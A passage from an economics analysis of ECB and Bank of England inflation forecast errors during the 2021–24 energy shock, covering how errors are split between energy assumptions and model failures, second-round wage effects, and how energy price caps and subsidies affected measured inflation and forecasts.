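In 2021 the problem was much larger than a slight bias. In the last quarter of that year, euro area wholesale prices were 540% higher than a year earlier for gas and 390% higher for electricity, both about four times the previous record rise. Traders did not expect these increases. ECB staff had also long used oil prices as their only energy assumption, because gas prices used to follow them closely. When gas prices stopped doing so, staff had to add assumptions for gas, electricity and carbon permits.

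The Bank of England made the same kind of mistake. According to Haskel, Martin and Brandt (2025), in *What explains recent UK inflation?*, its February 2021 forecast assumed that gas would cost 46 pence per therm in both 2022 and 2023. The price reached more than 350 pence in the third quarter of 2022. The Bank had raised its assumption by August 2021, but the assumed path was still 77% below the actual price a year later.

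Other rules for setting the energy price assumption would have helped little. Oil futures in 2021 implied slightly falling prices, so assuming a constant price would have been closer to the outcome. But Chahad and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the gain would have been minimal compared with the size of the errors.

### Splitting an error in two

To find out how much of an error came from an assumption, staff go back to the old forecast:

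1. They replace the assumed energy path with the actual one.
2. They run the model again and change nothing else.
3. They attribute the difference between the new forecast and the old one to the assumption.
4. They attribute the difference between the outturn and the new forecast to everything else.

The result depends on which model staff use for the rerun. Suppose that energy is the only influence on inflation. The forecaster assumed an energy price rise of x̂ and a pass-through of b, but the actual rise was x and the actual pass-through b\*. The forecast error is then

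b\*x − bx̂ = b(x − x̂) + (b\* − b)x

The first term on the right comes from the wrong energy path and the second from the wrong pass-through. If the forecaster assumed no rise in energy prices and a pass-through of 0.05, but energy prices actually rose by 100% and the pass-through was 0.08, the error is 8 points, of which 5 come from the path and 3 from the model. But if staff use a model they have since corrected for the rerun, all 8 points appear to come from energy.

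The choice of energy price matters too, because the bank takes wholesale prices from the market as an assumption, whereas consumer energy prices are part of the index it is trying to forecast. Feeding actual consumer energy prices into the model also removes any mistake staff made about how quickly wholesale prices would reach household bills.

Staff at the two central banks have made several such calculations, which differ in both respects. The most recent for the euro area is in *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model* (Angelini, Darracq Pariès and Zimic, 2025).

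| Study | Forecasts examined | What staff corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chahad and colleagues, 2022 | ECB, 2021 to early 2022 | Market and foreign assumptions, plus errors in consumer gas and electricity prices | About three-quarters of the errors explained |
| Angelini and colleagues | ECB model, December 2021 forecast for end of 2022 | Consumer energy and food prices, plus other assumptions | About 70% of the error due to energy and food |
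| Bank of England | August 2021 forecast for end of 2022 | Energy's direct contribution to consumer prices | About half of the error due to energy |
| Chahad and colleagues, 2024 | ECB, 2012 to early 2024, one year ahead | Oil, food, exchange rates, interest rates and foreign assumptions, but not gas | Typical error 29% smaller |

The three-quarters figure overstates how much came from market prices alone. Chahad and colleagues treated any error in consumer energy inflation that oil and the exchange rate did not explain as an effect of gas and electricity. That includes mistakes about the pass-through from wholesale to consumer prices, which they thought had become faster. The correlation between monthly movements in wholesale and consumer gas prices averaged 0.36 from 2005 to 2021 and reached 0.92 in the second half of 2021. In some countries, electricity costs reached consumers almost at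 once, rather than after three to twelve months as before.

The ECB (2024) later used models with a separate channel for gas and concluded that, even with perfect foresight of oil and gas prices, they would have significantly underpredicted energy inflation in 2022 and strongly overpredicted it in the first quarter of 2023. Before the pandemic, errors in the oil price assumption typically explained about 90% of the ECB's one-quarter-ahead errors in energy inflation, compared with about 40% from 2020 to 2023.

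The last row of the table looks less favourable to the energy explanation than the others, partly because it measures something different. Correcting the assumptions reduced the typical error (RMSE) one year ahead from 2.4 to 1.7 points. This is a 29% fall in the RMSE and a 50% fall in the average squared error, and either figure is a fair description. The calculation also covers the calm years before 2020 and leaves out gas. Even so, an error of 1.7 points is large for a bank that aims at 2% inflation, and it remained after staff had corrected all their assumptions about oil, food, exchange rates and foreign demand.

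### The Bank of England's 8.2 points

The Bank of England's August 2021 forecast for inflation in the last quarter of 2022 was 8.2 percentage points too low. Its staff divide the error roughly as follows.

| Source | Points | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 | The assumed path |
| World export prices, at normal pass-through | Almost 1 | The forecast path |
| World export prices, unusually strong pass-through | About 2 | The relation between import costs and consumer prices |
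| Remainder | About 1 | Unknown |

World export prices are the prices Britain's trading partners charge for their exports, excluding fuel. They rose because of shortages, strong demand for goods and the cost of energy in the exporting countries, so energy's full contribution was somewhat larger than 4 points. The Bank raised interest rates by far more than markets had expected in August 2021, which held inflation down a little, so the causes that raised inflation must add up to slightly more than 8.2 points.

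The Bank is right that energy and other global factors broadly account for the peak error, but only about 5 of the 8.2 points come from paths that turned out differently from those assumed. A further 2 points come from pass-through, which the Bank's models got wrong. Staff estimated this figure by looking at which consumer prices had risen, particularly those of goods, rather than by rerunning a model. It is a plausible interpretation of the error that the standard models left unexplained, but not independent evidence that pass-through had changed.

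The 4 points for energy also need care, because staff calculated them with a version of the Bank's main model whose treatment of energy was improved in response to the 2022 shock. As the formula above shows, using an improved model can attribute some of the old model's failures to energy news. Staff estimated the effect of world export prices at normal pass-through with the 2021 models, which is the stricter test.

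### The change of gas-price rule

By August 2022 the Bank knew that gas was extremely expensive, but not how long it would stay so. Its usual rule assumed that gas prices would follow the futures curve for six months and then stay constant, which kept them near their peak for the rest of the forecast, while futures markets implied a fall. The Monetary Policy Committee kept this rule for its main forecast and considered the futures path as an alternative. In November it switched to the futures path for the whole forecast. By then the government had capped household energy prices on the basis of futures, and the old rule would have made the forecast inconsistent with the cap.

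The assumed path of energy prices can change an inflation forecast by more than a percentage point. Suppose that gas costs 400 pence now and futures imply 200 pence a year later. Wholesale gas makes up half of a household's energy bill, and energy bills make up 5% of the price index. If the price follows futures, bills fall by 25%, which lowers inflation a year later by 1.25 points. If gas stays at 400 pence, bills don't change and energy contributes nothing to inflation.

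The constant price also has an indirect effect in the opposite direction. Households that face high bills for years have less to spend on other things, so output falls and inflation is lower later. In August and November 2022 the Bank forecast a prolonged fall in output, which did not happen. Bank staff attribute the error partly to the assumption about gas and partly to wholesale prices falling even faster than futures had implied. They also now think expensive energy reduces output by less than they assumed in their earlier models.

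The change of rule therefore brought the assumption closer to the outcome, but it doesn't prove that the futures rule is better. When oil prices were rising in 2021, assuming a constant price would have been slightly more accurate than using futures, and the Bank changed its rule only after gas had peaked. A forecaster who switches rules whenever one has just failed will tend to switch too late each time.

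The choice of gas rule can't explain one of the Bank's most conspicuous mistakes. In August 2022 the Bank forecast inflation of 13.1% for the last quarter of the year, but the rate was 10.75%. Kanngiesser and Willems note that this overestimate was larger than the Bank's worst underestimate at the same horizon, in February 2022. Both gas rules use futures for the first six months, so they would have given nearly the same forecast only one quarter ahead. The government's cap, announced after the August forecast, is a more likely cause.

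### Forecasts that stayed too low after gas became cheaper

The Bank's forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022 assumed higher energy prices over the following two years than actually occurred. If energy had been the only source of error, inflation should have been below those forecasts, but it was above them. Lloyd, Pill and Potjagailo report in *Inflation targeting and monetary policy in practice* that core and services inflation in Britain both exceeded 7% in 2023.

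Since August 2021, the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts have been too low on average by nearly 2 points for inflation and nearly 3 points for wage growth. The first section gave a larger inflation bias of 3.9 points for 2022–25, apparently because it includes forecasts made before August 2021, which missed the surge completely. Bank staff replaced all their conditioning assumptions with the actual paths and found that errors in the assumptions explained little of the inflation errors. World export prices explained some of them, because staff expected prices to fall for a long time and they fell only briefly. This mistake added about half a point to the average two-year error for forecasts made up to May 2023.

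The evidence covers only a few years. Forecasts from August 2021 to August 2025 provide 13 errors at the one-year horizon and five at the three-year horizon, and those five are not independent because successive forecasts overlap.

The euro area had a similar energy shock. Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026) report in *Learning from misses* that since 2023 both output and inflation there have tended to be lower than ECB staff forecast. A large energy shock therefore doesn't always leave inflation above forecast two years later.

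They also suggest that if output and inflation both turn out higher than forecast, or both lower, the surprise probably came from demand. If one is higher and the other lower, it probably came from supply, as when an energy shock raises prices and reduces output. Among the ECB's one-year-ahead errors since 2000, excluding 2020, about 55 fit the supply pattern and 45 the demand pattern.

In Britain, output growth and inflation have both been higher than forecast on average since 2022, as would happen if demand were stronger than expected. Bank of England staff now think the economy had less spare capacity than they believed at the time, because energy prices depressed output less than expected, government borrowing was higher than expected, and the economy's productive capacity was slightly smaller. Workers and firms may also have changed how they set pay and prices, but that alone would have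 raised inflation and reduced output, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a large shock can have more than a proportional effect

The Bank's main forecasting models are linear, so a rise in costs ten times as large has ten times the effect on prices. But changing a price takes time and may annoy customers, so many firms wait until their price is clearly wrong. The share of a cost increase that firms pass on to prices therefore depends on the size of the increase.

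Suppose that each firm changes its price only when it is at least 5% below or above the one it would like to charge. Before the shock, firms are spread evenly between 5% too high and 5% too low. Then costs rise, and every firm's desired price goes up by d per cent. Firms whose price is now more than 5% too low raise it to the desired level. For d up to 10, the share of firms that do so is d/10 and their average increase is 5 + d/2, so the average price rises by

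(d/10)(5 + d/2) = d/2 + d²/20

| Rise in desired price (%) | Firms that change their price (%) | Average price rise (%) | Pass-through (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.55 | 55 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.2 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 3.75 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

A model estimated in years when d was 1 or 2 would predict a price rise of 5.5% to 6% after a shock of 10%, when the actual rise would be 10%. Pass-through and the frequency of price changes increase together, even though no firm has changed its rule. A stable but curved relation of this kind could explain two findings that seem to conflict. Arce et al. (2024) found no apparent structural break after the pandemic in how energy prices affect inflation in the euro area or the United States. Angelini and colleagues found that stronger pass-through from energy to other prices would have removed about 60% of the ECB model's average error in core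 inflation.

Successive ECB studies also point to pass-through as a growing problem. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2023), in *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff*, found that the assumptions left half of the total error unexplained for the third quarter of 2022 and almost all of it for the fourth. They suggest that high inflation made it easier for firms to change prices and forced them to do so sooner. The fourth-quarter share matters less because the total error was by then back in its pre-pandemic range.

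Faster pass-through explains the peak in inflation better than its persistence. A firm that passes on its full cost increase this year has none left to pass on next year, so if pass-through had only become faster, inflation should have fallen back sooner than forecast. It did not, so something must have kept costs rising after the original shock.

*Here we go again?* (Greene, 2026), a speech by a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, describes how expectations and pay can make the effect of an oil shock on inflation larger and longer-lasting. Bank staff estimate that household inflation expectations react more strongly to oil shocks once inflation is above about 3.1%. When inflation is above that threshold and the labour market is tight, the same oil shock has raised inflation by more and for longer. Firms also expect to raise their own prices by about 0.3 points more over the next year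 when headline inflation rises by one point.

Greene compares 2022 with 2011, when energy prices also rose sharply but inflation stayed far below 11% and its slow-moving component rose less. British inflation went above 5% in 2011, well past the threshold, so crossing it can't alone explain the difference. Unemployment was much higher in 2011, which fits her point that workers need bargaining power as well as a reason to ask for higher pay. The gas shock of 2022 was also much larger, and two episodes aren't enough to separate these causes.

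### The Bernanke–Blanchard model

Bernanke and Blanchard's model of prices, wages and expectations, which the fifth section introduced for the United States, makes it possible to estimate second-round effects. Haskel, Martin and Brandt adapted it to Britain. Haskel sat on the Monetary Policy Committee during the surge, and Martin and Brandt work at the Bank. In simplified form, the model is

expected inflationₜ = kπ\* + (1 − k)πₜ₋₁

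wage growthₜ = expected inflationₜ + α(πₜ₋₁ − expected inflationₜ₋₁) + labour market tightnessₜ

πₜ = wage growthₜ + growth in other costsₜ

Here π is inflation and π\* is what people expect in the long run. The weight k is how much they rely on π\* instead of recent inflation. The α term represents "catch-up", in which workers whose pay fell behind unexpected inflation ask for part of the loss back in the next pay round. Growth in other costs includes energy, food and shortages.

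Suppose inflation is 2%, people expect 2% in the long run, and a rise in energy prices adds 4 percentage points to inflation in one year, after which energy prices stay at their new level. The table shows inflation in each year for three combinations of k and α, assuming the labour market has no further effect.

| Year | k = 0.9, no catch-up | k = 0.5, no catch-up | k = 0.9, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
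| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The first-year figure is the same in all three columns, so an error in that year depends on the energy path. Errors in later years depend on how people respond, and better gas forecasts would have done little to reduce them if the forecaster had k or α wrong.

Haskel and colleagues estimated the full model on quarterly British data from 1990 to early 2024, with four lags of each variable and a dummy for each of the two middle quarters of 2020. They measured labour market tightness by the number of vacancies per unemployed person. This ratio had averaged less than 0.4 historically and was 0.8 by September 2021. They found that

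- energy prices and supply chain problems explain most of the rise in inflation in 2021
- food prices and the tight labour market became important in 2022 and 2023
- workers recovered little of their lost pay through catch-up
- expectations stayed close to the target, closer than the model itself predicted
- wages and prices adjust more slowly than in the United States, so inflation takes longer to return to 2%.

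Bank staff ran the model from the end of 2019 with and without feedback from prices to wages, and used the difference to estimate second-round effects. These added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023, and then began to shrink. The average two-year forecast error was nearly 2 points, so second-round effects explain a substantial part of it but not all. The comparison is imperfect because the committee had already added its own allowance for persistence to the forecasts. Staff calculate that the errors would have been larger on average without that allowance.

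The estimate probably captures a real effect, but it was not available when the Bank needed it, because the coefficients come from data that include the surge. The model therefore describes what happened better than it could have predicted it. Haskel and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate a separate version on data up to 2019 to study what a forecaster could have known.

The labour market's contribution is less certain. The model takes labour market tightness as given, so if loose monetary policy caused the tightness, the effect appears under the labour market and not under policy. Estimates also differ by method. Haskel and colleagues cite 2023 IMF work that found only a small role for labour market tightness in Britain, along with larger energy and food shocks and less pass-through.

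The ECB's 2025 study reached similar conclusions about wages in the euro area. Given the actual energy, food and financial paths, its model predicted that pay and employment would fall because expensive imports and higher interest rates weakened the economy, but both rose fairly strongly. Angelini and colleagues improved the fit by increasing the effect of past inflation on wages by 25% and letting firms keep workers when output fell. They made these changes after seeing the errors, so the better fit shows which parts of the model were weak but does not test the new version.

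They also simulated what would have happened if long-run expectations had followed recent inflation as closely as they did in the United States in the 1970s. In the simulation, inflation in 2024 was 2 points higher. This supports the finding from Britain that anchored expectations limited second-round effects, though both results come from models that assume expectations have this effect.

### Relations the Bank underestimated

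Kanngiesser and Willems used a different method, which doesn't require anyone to rerun a model. Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh had developed it to test the IMF's growth forecasts. If a forecaster understands how wages affect inflation, the forecast of wages should not help to predict the error in the inflation forecast. They therefore estimated

inflation error = a + b × forecast wage growth

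with the wage forecast for two quarters ahead and the inflation error up to three years ahead. (They define errors with the opposite sign; the equation here uses outturn minus forecast.)

Suppose the Bank's models assume that each point of wage growth adds 0.5 points to inflation, and the true figure is 0.8. If the Bank correctly forecast wage growth of 2%, its inflation forecast would still be 0.6 points too low, and at 5% it would be 1.5 points too low. The error grows by 0.3 points for each point of wage growth, so the slope, b, is 0.3, the amount by which the models underestimate pass-through.

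For wages, b was positive at two and three years, which is the underestimated pass-through mentioned in the third section. Inflation was also lower than forecast when the Bank expected high unemployment. The Bank may have assumed too weak an effect of unemployment on inflation, or it may have overestimated the unemployment rate at which inflation is stable. The second mistake would produce errors in the same direction even if the Bank had judged the strength of that effect correctly.

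These relations were part of the forecasting process, so their errors can't be attributed to energy markets. But the results depend on the period. With data starting in 1997 instead of 2011, the finding for unemployment reverses, and the Bank appears to have assumed too strong an effect. Kanngiesser and Willems also found that higher interest rates reduced inflation by more than the Bank had assumed, an error in the other direction. The Bank calls the tests indicative, since each uses one variable and may pick up the effects of others.

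Bank staff also haven't ruled out the lasting change in behaviour mentioned in the third section. Workers may have become less willing to accept falls in real pay, or firms may now raise prices by more for a given rise in wages. OMFIF's *The danger of looking backwards* (2025) contrasts two explanations of persistent British wage growth: a rise in the unemployment rate at which inflation is stable, and a less flexible supply of workers since Brexit. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, has admitted to a blind spot in how the Bank assesses second-round effects, according to City AM's *Bank of England chief economist*. The evidence can't yet distinguish these possibilities from an ordinary shock that is fading slowly.

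### Institutions that grade their own errors

Nearly all these calculations come from staff of the institutions that made the forecasts. They chose the model for each rerun, decided which prices to treat as assumptions, and labelled the remainder. When the Bank classifies 2 points of unusual pass-through as a global factor, it makes a failure of its models look like something that happened abroad. In *The 2021-2022 inflation surges and the monetary policy response* (2024), Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, similarly concludes that the ECB would have raised rates earlier and more sharply with perfect foresight, but that its policy was broadly appropriate without hindsight. He may be right, but he helped to set that policy.

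The staff studies also report findings that embarrass their employers, such as bias in wage forecasts both before and after the pandemic. The Bank has published its evaluation code and data, so outsiders can check the statistical results, though they cannot check the reruns of its internal models as easily. Outside critics partly agree with the staff, since Castle and colleagues blame unpredictable shocks as well as the Bank's slow reactions. Haldane (2026), a former chief economist of the Bank, argues that central banks raised rates too late because they underestimated the strength and length of the shock and the likely persistence of inflation.

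The deeper objection is that forecasters choose their assumptions. A household or a finance minister who reads a forecast of 2.5% wants to know what inflation will be, not what it would be if the futures market were right. Calling the gas price an assumption does not make the error any smaller. Lambrias and Page (2019), in *The performance of the Eurosystem/ECB staff macroeconomic projections since the financial crisis*, had already found that unexpected oil price movements played a dominant role in the ECB's errors for headline inflation. If energy price assumptions keep producing the largest errors, forecasters should expect them to do so again.

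Bank staff reply that conditional forecasts are designed to support decisions about interest rates, not to be as accurate as possible. That is a fair defence of the method, because a committee can't raise the supply of gas, and separating the gas price from the rest of the forecast helps it see what its own decisions can affect. It justifies the forecast figures less well, since Kanngiesser and Willems found that errors were larger when the committee seemed uneasy with the market's path for interest rates. They concluded that the committee's own preferred path might have been more accurate.

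There is little evidence that staff could have forecast energy prices better than the market did. Nobody has shown that a central bank could have forecast a fourfold rise in gas prices in August 2021, and the alternative rules would barely have reduced the errors. But a bank that can't forecast gas prices can still work out what inflation would be if they doubled, without knowing how likely that is.

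## Price caps, subsidies and tax cuts: forecasting under new policy

In August 2022 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 13.1% for the last quarter of that year. Inflation was actually 10.8%, mainly because the government limited household energy bills five weeks after the Bank published its forecast. Price interventions are government measures that change what consumers pay. They become much easier to forecast once ministers announce them (see the second section), but ministers often change a measure soon after introducing it.

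### What counts as a price cut

The CPI tracks the prices households pay per unit. A policy that makes a unit of gas or electricity cheaper therefore lowers measured inflation, but a lump sum paid to households generally doesn't, even if it costs the government as much.

British households received both kinds of help in the winter of 2022–23. The Energy Price Guarantee limited the price per unit, and the government paid suppliers the difference. The ONS classified these payments as subsidies on products and used the reduced unit prices in the index. Households also received a £400 discount on their bills, which the ONS classified as a transfer that raised their income. It left the discount out of the index, as it had with a £150 rebate on council tax.

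Counting the £400 as a price cut would have lowered measured inflation by roughly two percentage points, because it was worth about a third of a typical bill over the six months in which households received it. Bond investors had watched for the classification decision because some government debt pays interest linked to inflation (Malay Mail, 2022). Most economists had expected the ruling, but forecasters had to predict it until 31 August. The ONS had said that it would assess an earlier £200 version of the discount only when it had more information.

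Other countries classified such support differently. In December 2022 the German government paid one monthly instalment of households' gas bills, and the German statistical office counted this as a price cut. Annual inflation rose from 3.2% in November 2023 to 3.7% in December, mainly because December's prices were compared with the lowered prices of a year earlier.

### The direct effect and the rebound

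For a measure that does enter the index, the direct effect is

reduction in inflation ≈ weight in the basket × price rise avoided

The ONS estimated that household energy prices rose by about 25% in October 2022 and would have risen by nearly 75% without the Energy Price Guarantee. Household energy then made up about 5.4% of the CPI, so avoiding a further rise of about 50 percentage points lowered inflation by about 2.7 points, from 13.8% to 11.1%.

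The effect reverses when the measure ends. The table shows how much a measure of this size changes annual inflation if the market price of energy stays high throughout.

| Months since the start | Measure lasts six months | Measure lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| 7–12 | 0 | −2.7 |
| 13–18 | +2.7 | 0 |
| 19–24 | 0 | 0 |
| 25–36 | 0 | +2.7 |

When a six-month measure ends, bills return to the level they would have reached without it, so annual inflation is also the same as without it. Six months later, annual inflation is 2.7 points higher than it would have been, because bills are compared with those the measure held down. A forecaster who knows a measure's size but not its length can therefore be wrong by 2.7 points in either direction more than a year ahead. If the market price falls below the capped price before the measure ends, bills do not rebound.

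### The Energy Price Guarantee

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, already capped what suppliers could charge most households, but the cap followed wholesale costs and involved no subsidy. In the summer of 2022 the cap was about to rise steeply.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Ofgem's cap puts a typical annual bill at just under £2,000 |
| 4 August | The Bank assumes a rise of about 75% in October, to around £3,500, and forecasts 13.1% inflation |
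| Late August | Ofgem announces a rise of 80% |
| Early September | A new government limits the typical bill to £2,500 for two years, a rise of 27% |
| 17 October | The government shortens the guarantee to six months and starts a review of what should follow |
| 3 November | The Bank forecasts 10.9% inflation for the last quarter |
| 16 November | The ONS reports inflation of 11.1% in October, the peak |

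The price of gas rose from 7.8 to 10.3 pence per kilowatt hour, instead of the 14.8 pence expected without the guarantee. Electricity rose from 27.2 to 34.0 pence, instead of 51.9 pence.

The Bank of England normally includes only announced policy in its forecasts, but in the October decision the government said that support would continue after March in some cheaper form, without saying what form. The Bank therefore assumed that for a further 18 months the typical bill would be halfway between £2,500 and the level implied by gas futures. It also published an estimate that if bills were £500 a year higher than assumed, inflation would be about one point higher than forecast after a year and slightly less than one point lower after two. The direct-effect formula gives almost the same figure for the first year, because £500 is 20% of £2,500 and 20% of 5.4% is 1.1 points.

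The halfway assumption was sensible, since assuming no support would have contradicted what the government had just said. But it was soon out of date. On 17 November the government set the typical bill at £3,000 from April 2023, and the following March it decided to keep it at £2,500 until the end of June. By July wholesale prices had fallen so far that Ofgem's cap was below the guarantee, so households never experienced the rebound. The Bank's November forecast for inflation in the third quarter of 2023 was 7.9%, but the actual rate was 6.7%. Lower energy bills than the Bank had assumed probably explain much of this error.

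### Was the August forecast wrong?

The Bank of England's August forecast was about 2.3 points too high, but the Bank had stated that it depended on policies announced by then, including the May support package. Adding back the 2.7 points that the guarantee removed gives inflation of about 13.5%, so as a conditional forecast it was about 0.4 points too low.

The Bank's own revisions support this. Between August and November it cut its estimate of energy's direct contribution to inflation at the end of 2022 by 2¾ points, from 6½ to 3¾, but lowered its overall forecast by only 2.2 points. It must therefore have raised the contribution it expected from everything else by about half a point. The guarantee made the August forecast for energy bills much too high, which hid a small underestimate of other prices.

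This defence doesn't help someone who used the forecast to plan a budget or negotiate a pay deal. The Bank expected the typical bill in October to be about three times its level a year earlier, and a forecaster free to predict policy might have expected any government to respond to such a rise. The size of the response was much harder to predict. A subsidy half as large would have left inflation at about 12.5% in October, and a complete freeze of bills would have put it below 10%.

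A central bank also has good reasons not to guess what a government will do. If it had published a forecast that assumed a large subsidy, it would have appeared to recommend one or to announce it on the government's behalf. The convention of assuming only announced policy avoids this, but it makes forecasts unreliable when current policy looks hard to sustain.

### Forecasts that provoke policy

Publishing a forecast may also change the outcome. Suppose inflation will be 13% if the government does nothing, and that ministers will introduce a subsidy that would cut inflation by 2.5 percentage points if the official forecast is above 12%.

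- If the bank publishes 13%, ministers act and inflation is 10.5%.
- If the bank publishes 10.5%, ministers do nothing and inflation is 13%.

No published forecast can be right in this case. Publishing any figure above 12% leads to inflation of 10.5%, and publishing any figure of 12% or less leads to inflation of 13%. The bank might predict inflation correctly in private, but publishing that prediction would make it wrong.

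If ministers respond gradually, an accurate forecast does exist. Suppose that they remove 0.8 points of inflation for each point by which the forecast F exceeds 10%. Then

inflation = 13 − 0.8 × (F − 10)

and the forecast equals the outcome at about 11.7%. But publishing 11.7% brings a smaller subsidy than publishing 13%, and leaves inflation about one point higher than the 10.6% that would follow the inaccurate warning. A forecaster who cares about accuracy alone would choose the forecast that does less to reduce inflation.

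It is unclear whether anything like this happened in 2022. The guarantee came soon after the Bank's forecast, but in between, Ofgem announced an 80% rise in its price cap, telling households directly what they would pay. High gas prices had led to both the forecast and Ofgem's decision, and would have put pressure on ministers even if the Bank had published nothing. The Bank's forecast probably added to that pressure, but there is no good way to measure by how much.

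Interest rates are a clearer case of a forecast giving policymakers a reason to depart from its assumptions, because the Bank sets its rate but takes the future path from financial markets. In November 2022 it forecast that inflation would fall to 0.0% in three years if rates followed the path markets expected, which peaked at about 5¼%. The 0.0% forecast was a reason to think rates would not follow that path, and most of the committee said they would probably peak lower. But the Bank did raise its rate to 5¼% by August 2023, so the assumed path doesn't explain why inflation was well above zero three years after the forecast.

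### The path that nobody observes

We can't observe what inflation would have been without the UK's Energy Price Guarantee, so every estimate of the guarantee's effect requires a model or a set of assumptions. The ONS replaced the capped energy prices with the prices expected without the guarantee, left the rest of the index unchanged, and called the result indicative. This method works well for a single month, because other prices have little time to react, but is less reliable over longer periods.

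One difficulty is that the energy price without the measure must itself be forecast. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), a British research institute, estimated in September 2022 that the guarantee would reduce inflation by 3–4 points over 2023. Its *Inflation Slows with the Energy Price Cap Mitigating Further Rises* (2022) included in this figure the guarantee's protection against further rises in Ofgem's cap, which economists then expected in January and April. Two months later, *Inflation Set to Fall in Early 2023* (2022) repeated the figure but noted that gas prices had fallen substantially since September, so the guarantee would prevent smaller rises.

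Other reactions could make the true effect larger or smaller than the simple calculation implies:

- Cheaper energy encourages households to use more of it. NIESR warned that the guarantee would keep demand for gas high when supply could hardly increase, which tends to raise the wholesale price. Without the guarantee, the market price might have been lower than the one used in the calculation.
- Households with smaller bills have more to spend on other things. The Bank estimated that its assumed energy support would raise output by about 0.3% by the end of its forecast, and warned that extra demand could push up other prices.
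- Lower headline inflation may reduce pay demands and expected inflation, which would lower prices further. This would matter more if expectations react strongly once inflation is high, as Greene argues.

The simple calculation overstates the effect because it leaves out the higher wholesale price and the extra demand, and understates it because it leaves out lower pay demands. Nobody has convincingly separated these effects for Britain. The estimate of 2.7 points for October 2022 is therefore fairly reliable, but the estimates for 2023 depend much more on their assumptions.

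### German, French and Spanish measures

Governments elsewhere in Europe limited energy prices in different ways. CETEx's *Fiscal and structural resilience building responses to inflation* (2025) compares the approaches of France, Germany and Spain. It also covers measures to increase the supply of gas. These matter for forecasting because, unlike consumer subsidies, they can lower the wholesale price.

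| Measure | What the government limited | Incentive to save energy | Effect on the price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| British guarantee | Price of every unit households used | Weaker | Lower unit price |
| German price brake | Price of 80% of past use | Preserved | Lower average price |
| French tariff shield | Rise in regulated tariffs | Weaker | Smaller and later price rises |
| Iberian gas cap | Price of gas burned in power stations | Slightly weaker | Cheaper wholesale electricity |

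The German brake set a price of 12 cents per kilowatt hour for gas on 80% of a household's past use, and the household paid the market price for the rest. If the market price was 20 cents, a household that used as much as before paid an average of 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 20 = 13.6 cents, or 32% less. But it still saved 20 cents for each kilowatt hour it cut. NIESR suggested a variable price cap for Britain for similar reasons. The German design reduces the feedback from the subsidy to wholesale prices, which makes simple calculations of its effect more reliable. It also complicates the price index, because the average price depends on how much gas households use.

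France acted earlier, freezing regulated gas tariffs from late 2021. It limited the rise in regulated electricity tariffs to 4% in 2022 and allowed rises of 15% in early 2023. The French statistical office estimated in 2022 that this tariff shield had halved the effect of energy prices on inflation. On the common European measure, inflation peaked at 10.6% in the euro area in October 2022 and at 7.3% in France in February 2023. France differs from its neighbours in other ways, so the shield can't explain the whole gap, but the later peak is consistent with it having postponed part of the price rise.

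Spain and Portugal intervened in the wholesale electricity market by capping the price of gas used in power stations. The most expensive power station needed to meet demand sets the price for all electricity sold at that hour. This is often a gas-fired one, so limiting its fuel cost also lowers the price of power from wind and nuclear plants. *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (2025) estimates the effect by training a machine-learning model on market data and using it to predict Spanish electricity prices from June 2022 to February 2023 with the uncapped price of gas. It estimates that the cap lowered the average market price by about €72 per megawatt hour, or 37%, which implies an average of roughly €124 instead of €195.

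This large effect differs from the saving on household bills because consumers had to pay part of the compensation that gas-fired plants received for selling at a loss, and the market price excludes that payment. The model seems to use boosted trees, which can't extrapolate far beyond their training data. If gas without the cap would have been more expensive than any price in that data, the model would understate the effect.

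### Lower inflation first, higher inflation later

Angelini, Bańkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The macroeconomic impact of euro area discretionary fiscal policy measures*, simulated the euro area economy without any of the new tax and spending measures that governments had introduced since 2020. They averaged the results of two sets of models that ECB staff use for projections. They found that the measures lowered inflation in 2022, mainly because energy support reduced the peak, and raised it afterwards, especially in 2023 and 2024.

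Inflation later rose because governments withdrew their energy support and because the stimulus of earlier years had by then strengthened demand. Anyone who knew when each measure would end could predict the size of the rebound caused by the withdrawal. The demand effect was much harder to predict, and it came partly from pandemic spending unrelated to energy.

The simulations held interest rates constant, so they leave out any ECB response. The estimates also depend heavily on how much of a subsidy is assumed to reach consumers rather than stay in firms' profits. SUERF's *The fiscal sources of euro area inflation* reaches a similar conclusion with a version of the Bernanke–Blanchard model. It finds that changes in taxes on products, net of subsidies, held inflation down in both the pandemic and the energy crisis, but that fiscal measures as a whole added a modest and growing amount to inflation,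 partly through wages and expectations. The paper warns that inflation may last longer if governments withdraw stimulus too late.

In the ECB study of forecast errors described earlier, Angelini and colleagues found that fiscal measures ECB staff had not anticipated in December 2021 lowered inflation in 2023 relative to the forecast. The effect reversed in early 2024 as governments removed some of the measures. This doesn't conflict with the simulations, in which fiscal policy raised inflation in 2023, because the study compares actual policy with what staff assumed in late 2021. It therefore leaves out the delayed effects of most pandemic spending, which staff already knew about. The study also feeds actual consumer energy prices into the model, so it probably attributes most of a price cap's effect to energy rather than fiscal policy. The fiscal part alone therefore doesn't show how much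 price caps contributed to the ECB's errors.

### When the policy itself breaks the model

A forecaster who knows about a measure in advance can still misjudge its effect. In *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) show that a policy change can make a model fail even if nothing else in the economy changes. Suppose that a policy instrument, such as a subsidy or an interest rate, affects some intermediate variable with a coefficient of β, and that this variable affects inflation with a coefficient of γ. Changing the instrument by δ should then change inflation by γβδ. If the true coefficients after the change are γ\* and β\*, the expected error is

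expected error = (μ\* − μ) + (γ\*β\* − γβ)δ

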